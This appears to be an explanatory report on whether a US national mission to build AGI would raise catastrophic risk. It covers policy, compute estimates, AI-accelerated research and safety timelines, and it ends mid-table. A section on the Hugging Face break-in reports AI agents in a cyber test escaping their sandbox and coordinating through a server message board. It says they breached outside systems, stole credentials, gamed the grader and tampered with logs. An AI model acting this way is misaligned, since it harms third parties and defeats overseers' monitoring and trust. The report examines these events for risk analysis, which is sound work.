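# Would a national mission to build AGI and superintelligence raise catastrophic risk?

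## What a national mission to build AGI would be

A national mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a government programme that makes AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, a national goal and directs money, computing power, people and law towards it. The idea entered official debate in the United States in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Supporters expect a government-led effort to reach AGI before China does and to guard it better than private companies can. Critics expect it to rush the development of a dangerous technology, provoke rival states and hide the work from the public. They disagree largely about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of a great-power war, a lasting loss of human control over AI,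 permanent tyranny or human extinction.

AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if there were an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described that possibility in 1965, and it is why proposals to build AGI are usually proposals about superintelligence as well.

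Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Operators can repair a badly aligned system if they can still switch it off, so the worst outcomes require both alignment and control to fail. Misuse is a separate danger, because an aligned superintelligence controlled by a would-be tyrant would do what he wanted.

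### The proposal and its model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, that a technology with such military importance needed a proper chain of command, and that a national lead would allow more time for safety work. He thought the government would probably form a joint venture with the AI laboratories and the large cloud-computing firms, an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to seizing the companies.

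Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea in its annual report of 19 November 2024. Party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's twelve members, and it can only make recommendations. The report contained 32 of them, and the first, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

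The commission also asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, with funds, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. US agencies mostly spend money that Congress votes a year at a time, which makes it hard to promise a company that the government will still be buying its computing power in five years. Multiyear authority would let an agency put that promise in a contract, and the company could build capacity knowing it had a buyer. The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority the government gives its orders for industrial goods. A supplier must fill a DX order before any lower-rated or commercial order. For AI, that could mean that chips, transformers and turbines went to the mission's data centres while other customers waited.

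The commission did not set out an investment plan. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, defended the recommendation by arguing that, historically, countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to want to be first, but it does not show that a government programme is the way to get there, or that the technology is safe to have first. The commission was still pressing the case in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken. Axios described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, and little intention in Washington of regulating the AI industry.

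The Manhattan Project, one model for a national mission to build AGI, was a government program in which private firms did much of the work. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942, with General Leslie Groves in command and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as head of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It tested a bomb about three years after the Army took charge. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of them on building sites and in plants, and it cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and even Los Alamos ran under a contract with the University of California. But the government owned the plants, the material and the weapons, Groves kept most workers from knowing what they were making, and the president had the final say on using the bomb.

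A national mission to build AGI would enter an existing industry, whereas no company was building atomic bombs for sale when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. Companies already train the most capable AI models, and hundreds of millions of people use them. The mission would have to replace this industry, absorb it or pay it, and those are quite different programmes.

### Four forms of mission

In a state-run laboratory, the government employs the researchers, owns the computers and holds the model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them effectively has the model. Officials decide what to train, how long to test it and who may use it. Private laboratories can keep competing with the state-run one unless a law stops them or the government takes all the chips, so setting up a state-run laboratory does not by itself end the race between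 companies.

A merger under state direction would end that race, at least inside the country. The government would bring the leading companies' staff and computing power into one project, by contract, pressure or statute. The companies might survive as employers and shareholders, much as DuPont did, but the state would control the model weights and their deployment. Aschenbrenner predicted roughly this arrangement.

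State support for competing companies leaves them in charge. The government buys their services, speeds up permits for power plants and data centres, shares intelligence about foreign spies, and gives their orders priority. Each company keeps its own weights and decides what to train and release, subject to any conditions in its contracts. The commission's two specific measures fall into this category because they would give money and priority to several firms, and Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the whole proposal as a public-private partnership. The term "Manhattan Project" implies much more state control than multiyear contracts and a DX rating would create. Congress could attach conditions strict enough to create that much control, but the recommendation does not specify any.

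In an AI-for-science programme, the state applies AI to physics, materials, medicine or energy, usually on its own supercomputers, and controls the resulting specialised models and data. Companies keep control of the frontier general-purpose models and may license them to government scientists. Strictly speaking, this is not a mission to build AGI, but it can leave a government with computers, staff and habits of collaboration that such a mission would need.

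These arrangements differ in who can halt a training run that looks dangerous. In a state laboratory or a government-directed merger, an official can, and may be the only person who can. If the state only supports the companies, each chief executive can halt his own company's run, but he knows that competitors may continue theirs. An energy secretary in charge of a science programme has no say over the frontier models.

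### Where United States policy stands

American policy up to late 2026 combines state support for companies with an AI-for-science programme. In January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). That December, a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), linked AI leadership to national security and dominance, and sought them through light regulation of industry. Both orders left the building of frontier models to private companies.

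The Genesis Mission comes closest to the commission's language. Trump signed the order for it on 24 November 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) presented it as a new effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The order also framed AI as a decisive race between nations, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. But the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the energy secretary to set up and run a research platform, the "American Science and Security Platform", which offers scientists high-performance computing, including the national laboratories' supercomputers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) described a "closed-loop" system for experiments. In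 such a system, AI proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the results shape the next proposal. CIO Dive listed four goals, none of which is AGI: faster discovery, a better return on public research spending, higher productivity and energy dominance.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attack and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's central mechanism, according to the Brennan Center, lets developers submit a frontier model for up to 30 days of classified government testing before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary and gives officials early access to a model while its developer keeps control of it.

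On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which changes the government's term for AI but founds no laboratory and sets no target for capability. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives the new term the old one's legal definition. That definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarised, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, such as a bank's fraud filter. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name was already a technical term, and researchers still use it to mean AI beyond human ability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days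 to propose a new statutory definition, so the legal meaning may change. In late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump put it in a post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities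 and on the government's role (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

The Force has so far acted as a coordinating committee. It commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", planned ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and did not discuss new laws, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Its three committees deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, Clayton told CNBC, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The charter leaves ultimate responsibility for a model's risks with the laboratory that made it, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*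 reported that the Force will not be a research laboratory. A similarly named task force at the Justice Department, announced on 5 November, coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

These measures bring intelligence and defence officials closer to the frontier laboratories, but none of them is a project to build superintelligence. The arrangement is also easy to change. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju*, the charter lets the White House chief of staff extend the Force or hand its functions to another agency. Clayton's view of the stakes is close to the commission's. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. Democrats in Congress have objected that the Force is too weak. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it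 lacks a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a mission would raise catastrophic risk depends on what would happen without it. One alternative is the current race between companies, in which several developers train frontier models under commercial pressure, follow a voluntary accord on outside audits, and show their models to the government early if they choose to. A mission might well look safer than that, because it could reduce the number of competitors, protect the weights better, and give somebody the authority to stop development.

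The other alternative is a coordinated slowdown, in which the leading companies, and eventually the leading states, agree to hold back. This is no longer only an academic idea. N1 reported that industry leaders and lawmakers called for a possible slowdown after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of cyber incidents involving their new models. A crash programme to be first to reach superintelligence looks like the more dangerous choice when compared with an agreed slowdown, even if the programme itself is exactly the same.

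Whether a mission raises the risk depends on how likely slowing would be without one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% under the company race, 8% under a mission and 4% under coordinated slowing. If *q* is the chance that slowing would happen without a mission, the risk without a mission is 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*, per cent. The mission is safer only if *q* is below one third, since the risk without it is then above 8%. Two people could therefore agree about every danger of AI and every merit of government and still disagree about the mission because they estimate *q* differently. Someone who puts *q* at 10% gets a risk of 9.4% without a mission and should favour one, while someone who puts it at 50% gets 7% and should oppose it.

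The calculation treats *q* as fixed by outside events, but a mission would probably change the prospects for later restraint. A government that has declared a race may find it harder to persuade Beijing that it wants to stop. An advocate can answer that a state that controls all domestic frontier development can sign an agreement and keep it, whereas competing companies cannot. The risk under a mission takes into account the chance that it ends in such an agreement, so this disagreement also affects the 8% estimate.

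It makes sense to compare a national mission first with the race between companies, because that race will continue if Congress and the president do nothing more. The mission also has to be compared with coordinated slowing. Even if a mission were better than the race, that would not justify one if restraint were achievable, though showing that slowing is the best option would be of little use if no one could bring it about. The comparison also depends on the form of the mission, since state support for competing companies would largely be the same race with more money.

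### How a mission could change the risk

Most directly, a mission could bring AGI sooner by providing more chips, electricity and money. That would leave less time for alignment research and for the public to decide what it wants. A mission would also change the competition between developers, and therefore how much safety work each thinks it can do without falling behind. Merging the developers would remove domestic rivals, while subsidies would strengthen all of them. If the mission gave the United States a longer lead over China, the government could use that lead to proceed more cautiously or to press further ahead.

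Other states would react. China might start its own crash programme, try to steal the weights or sabotage the data centres. In the worst case, a state that feared permanent defeat might launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from gaining a future advantage. At home, secrecy would protect the project from spies, but it would also keep outside scientists, courts and voters from noticing the project's mistakes, while a few officials gained control of an extremely powerful tool. But a state can also take precautions that a company cannot, such as defending a site with soldiers, compelling every domestic developer to meet one safety standard, and negotiating a treaty with means of checking that the other side complies.

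A long US lead reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it also gives China more reason to fear the United States. Secrecy helps preserve that lead but prevents China from seeing whether the United States is using the time to proceed carefully or to build weapons.

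## How much sooner a mission would bring AGI

Any time a mission saved would come mostly from giving developers more effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the computation raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency have both grown quickly for years without a mission, so a mission would save only the time companies would have needed to reach the same point themselves.

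### Turning computing power into months

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a mission multiplies it once by *k*. Without the mission, a developer would reach the same level after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. The time saved is therefore

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of *g* = 15 a year. If pooling gave one project ten times the effective compute of the leading company, it would then reach AGI ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years sooner, or about ten months. With three times as much, it would get there about five months sooner.

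The gain is one-off, because growth afterwards continues at the old rate. A mission that raised the growth rate would keep saving time for as long as the higher rate lasted. If it doubled the yearly growth of training compute from fivefold to tenfold, *g* would rise from 15 to 30, and progress that would have taken three years would take about two years and five months. That saves roughly two and a half months for each year that AGI would otherwise be away. Faster growth therefore saves more time the further away AGI is, whereas a one-off jump saves the same ten months as long as AGI is at least ten months away.

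Epoch AI's estimates support the fivefold figure. In *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the research institute estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and elsewhere it gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Efficiency is harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, slightly below the assumed threefold, and at that rate a tenfold jump saves eleven months instead of ten. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a fuller measure would have to cover what models can do as well as how well they predict text.

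Growth in training compute may slow, however, which would increase the time a mission saves by pooling companies' compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster than that partly because developers train for longer, but Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile once they last about nine months, which on current trends happens around 2027. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still grew threefold, a tenfold jump in training compute would save about 14 months.

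All of this assumes that AGI arrives at some fixed level of effective compute, which may be wrong. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, but the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. The faster rise came with a new method, in which models work through a problem at length before they answer. If AGI needs another new method, ten times the chips would help researchers test their ideas sooner but wouldn't guarantee that anyone had the right idea.

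### What a government can add

Pooling chips would be the quickest step, because the chips already exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their shares were equal, merging them would triple what any one of them had. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that consolidating American compute would provide four to five times as much as the largest existing project has, which by the formula would save six or seven months. To reach tenfold, the government would probably have to take chips that now serve other companies' customers. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so moving a chip into the mission's training run would usually mean turning away a paying user.

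The "DX" rating that the congressional commission wanted would give the mission first priority for new chips and equipment, but it wouldn't increase the supply. The US government could tell Nvidia, an American company, which customers to supply first. It has much less power over the Taiwanese factories that make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

Faster power and permits look like the most useful contribution a mission could make, since construction delays already hold companies back. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five. Berg and Ho expected government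 backing to shorten this considerably, because officials could use the Defense Production Act to prioritise orders for generators or requisition the output of existing plants. The grid still limits what officials can do, because electricity taken from a nearby plant has to be replaced and faster permits don't supply transformers.

Classified data would probably save a mission little time. Satellite images, intercepted messages and records of nuclear tests could improve a model at military or scientific tasks, but frontier developers show no sign of being short of data in general. The non-profit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw no evidence that data would significantly hold back the company's progress over the following year, though it was not confident of this. A model trained on classified data also becomes classified, which would make it hard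 to sell.

People are the other scarce resource. A mission could appeal to patriotism, bring in scientists from the national laboratories, and stop rival teams from solving the same problem twice. But it couldn't quickly add to the small number of people who know how to train a frontier model, and it might lose some of them. Security clearances are ordinarily open only to American citizens and can take many months, and many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad. Other researchers would object to the work. Google let its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. A merged project would be less able than Google to ignore such a protest, because the people who left would take much of its knowledge with them.

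### How large an "AI Manhattan Project" could get

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, made the most detailed public estimate. They imagined a project, started by the US government, that pools private computing power and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed the money and political support would be there and asked how large a training run the supply of chips and electricity would allow. They estimated about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They put this about two years ahead of the trend.

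The figure comes from two calculations. The first assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware, and that the computing power each dollar buys grows 30% a year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed would yield 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project gets nearly all the AI chips in the country. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations.

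Berg and Ho estimated that such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this feasible, since American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that they had not planned in 2021. They were less sure about chip supply and timing. A war over Taiwan could prompt a national project and cut off its chips at the same time, and very large runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time regardless of funding.

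By the formula, a two-year lead in training compute would bring AGI about 14 months sooner. Two years of scaling at fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 25, but effective compute would grow that much in less time because efficiency also improves. Berg and Ho's result for consolidation alone, "about a year", shrinks in the same way to the six or seven months given above.

Companies have since passed the project's budget, but none has concentrated nearly as many chips. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, one eighteenth of the 27 million the run would use. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The power estimate looks low. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, and at that ratio of power to chips the run would need about 18 gigawatts, although newer chips should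 reduce that.

A single site now looks unable to meet the date of late 2027, because a gigawatt data centre begun in late 2026 would open around the end of 2028. A mission could instead try to link existing sites into one training run. To reach Berg and Ho's figure, that run would have to be about 400 times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations and is the largest publicly known run that Epoch AI lists. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so the gap may be smaller.

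### Whether private money leaves anything to add

Sceptics of a mission can point out that companies already spend more on AI than any government would. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft began 2026 planning at least $640 billion of capital spending, and by the end of October they had raised their guidance to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. The table compares this spending with Berg and Ho's figures for the two historical programmes, scaled to the American economy of 2025.

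| Spending in one year | Amount at today's scale | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA, at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four technology firms, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% |

As a share of GDP, the four firms are therefore spending about six times what the Manhattan Project did at its peak and three times what Apollo did at its peak. Not all of this spending is on AI or in the United States. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, and warehouses and delivery took much of the rest. But even if a third of the four firms' total went to things other than AI, the remainder would be twice Apollo's share. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Finance.ua's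 *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The sceptics are right about total spending. Another $122 billion from the government, the equivalent of the Manhattan Project at its peak, would add a sixth to the four firms' spending. By the formula, a one-sixth increase in effective compute would bring AGI about three weeks sooner.

The same money would matter much more if one developer got all of it. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. An extra $122 billion would give it about four times as much compute, which would bring AGI six months sooner. But the supply of chips is limited, so many of the extra chips would come from its competitors, and the effect would be much like pooling the developers' chips.

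Public money could also matter if private money ran short. After the four firms announced their third-quarter results, they lost about $900 billion in market value, and all of them except Microsoft had spent more cash than they took in, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering $95 billion. If investors cut their funding, the race between companies would slow, and a government that kept the spending going would bring AGI forward by more than the table suggests. There is little sign yet that the firms will spend less, and Fitzgerald thought they would probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

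### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each improvement can make the next one come faster. A small head start can then turn into a large gap in capability, provided that rivals don't find a way to catch up. For example, if an American project is ten months ahead of its nearest rival at the historical pace, the rival lacks ten months' worth of progress. If automation doubles the pace, the same ten-month lead equals twenty months of progress at the historical pace.

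If the pace of progress doubles, a company makes a tenfold gain by itself in five months instead of ten, so a mission that gets the same gain by pooling would bring AGI only five months sooner. It would save more time if its additional chips also sped up the research, by letting it run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers.

Much depends on whether the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues defined a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

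*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithmic progress on the rate of further progress. It is well below 1 in older industries, where ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The term *b* is the effect of better algorithms on what AI can do, and *c* is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of discovery. If the sum exceeds 1, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than 1%, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless somebody keeps adding people or computing power.

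Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, they calculated that the condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain per point at 9% since the launch of coding agents. By that estimate, the loop was not sustaining itself in September 2026, but they found ample evidence that the gain had been rising and did not rule out its passing 15% soon.

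METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published seven weeks later, gave stronger evidence of acceleration. METR, where Cunningham also works, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers.

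The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch index, but that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up after a weak spell, or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this partly by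 arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary too widely to settle the matter. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

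Anthropic has its own index of research automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, a forecast quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The trend covers only a few months, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. An AI that leads projects under human supervision is also still some way from replacing its supervisors. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

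None of this evidence meets Cunningham and colleagues' test, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its progress sped up. But a merger could strengthen the loop. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that when organisations share their improvements, research across all of them can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research would. Rival companies try to keep their best methods from one another, but in a merged project they could share them. If the model's result holds for real laboratories, the merger might bring AGI forward by much more than the ten months that pooling chips would save.

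### How state control could slow development

A government could also manage the merger badly. It would have to combine several companies' staff, code and management, as well as chips of different designs, such as Google's own processors and Nvidia's. If the reorganisation delayed research by six months, it would more than cancel the five months gained from tripling the computing power.

Secrecy could do more lasting damage. A mission that told its researchers as little as Groves told most of his workers would lose the benefit of shared discoveries. Suppose state control cut the growth of efficiency from threefold to twofold a year, while compute still grew fivefold. A mission with a threefold pool of compute would then bring AGI sooner only if AGI would otherwise have been less than about 2.7 years away. With a tenfold pool, the limit would be about 5.7 years.

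The Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy need not slow research so much. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions, and the project moved quickly. An AI mission could likewise restrict access to the laboratory as a whole and let people talk freely inside it. But they would still need security clearances first, and unlike Los Alamos, which started from nothing, the mission would be taking over research that was already moving fast.

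Investors pay for data centres because they expect to profit from AI, and many would stop if they thought the government was about to take over the business. Congress would then have to replace private spending, at three times Apollo's share of GDP, just to keep up the present pace. If the government supported competing companies instead, it would avoid that problem and most of the friction of a merger. But it would also give up the pooled chips and shared methods, so it could bring AGI forward mainly through quicker permits and more electricity.

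## What less time does to safety work and public deliberation

A mission that brought AGI ten months sooner would leave ten months less for alignment research and public debate, though extra labour could make up for some of the loss. Searching a large body of code for security holes is easy to speed up, because a hundred teams can each search a hundredth of it. But testing how a model behaves over six months of use takes six months whatever the budget, and a legislature needs time for hearings before it votes. A mission's effect on safety therefore depends on how much of this slow work remains when it begins, and on whether it funds more people and machines for the work that can be sped up.

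### Work that money can and cannot speed up

Suppose that making AGI safe takes 12 months of work in which each step depends on the one before, followed by work that would take one team another 12 months but that any number of teams could share. With 24 months available, one team can do it all. If a mission brings AGI in 14 months, only two months remain for the second part, so it needs six times the labour. With *T* months available, *S* months of sequential work and *D* team-months of work that teams can share, the number of teams required is

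*D* / (*T* − *S*)

This number rises steeply as *T* approaches *S*. A mission that pooled American computing power and saved six months would need twice the labour for the second part, and one that saved 11 months would need 12 times as much. If less than 12 months remain, the work can't be finished in time on any budget.

Six times the labour may not be enough even with 14 months, because few tasks can be divided so neatly among more people. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to take time from their own work to train the new ones, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

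Much alignment work is sequential because researchers learn from each model what to change in the next. They train a model, find out how it misbehaves, work out why, alter the training and try again. Faster AI assistants could shorten the thinking between these steps, so the work might take less than the 12 months in the example. But they can't speed up the discovery of a fault that appears only after months of use.

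An advocate of a mission can reply that some safety work can't begin until models are close to AGI, because weaker models don't have the same faults. On this view, time before then is less useful than time between building a dangerous model and training its successor. A mission that reached AGI early and then waited a year could do more useful safety work than companies that reached it later and didn't pause, and this argument is sound if the mission does wait.

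The harm from losing ten months depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows. A mission that cuts the time before AGI from 24 months to 14 makes a difference if the work takes between 14 and 24 months. It makes none if the work takes six months, which fits in either period, or 20 years, which fits in neither. Suppose every length from zero to ten years is equally likely. The chance that the work is unfinished when AGI arrives is then 80% with 24 months and about 88% with 14.

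Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, ten months are a small part of the shortfall, and a mission would do more harm by making that agreement harder to reach than by losing those months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

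Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to notice and understand a failure. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running software, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, required them to break into programs and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on those tasks did much of the damage.

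OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the agents could download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about that time, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

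On 27 June an alarm led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and stole credentials. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting.

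More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, and the repairs they approved took only two days.

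The outside review was brief too. Three investigators, one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

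According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the missed warnings of May and June. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months.

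OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the break-in, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and grading code, and the training rewarded them for it. Finding a pattern like this takes time because researchers first have to learn what to search for in the records. OpenAI improved its automated search only after it had seen the behaviour in the break-in.

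### How long the companies stopped

Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work several times in 2026. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
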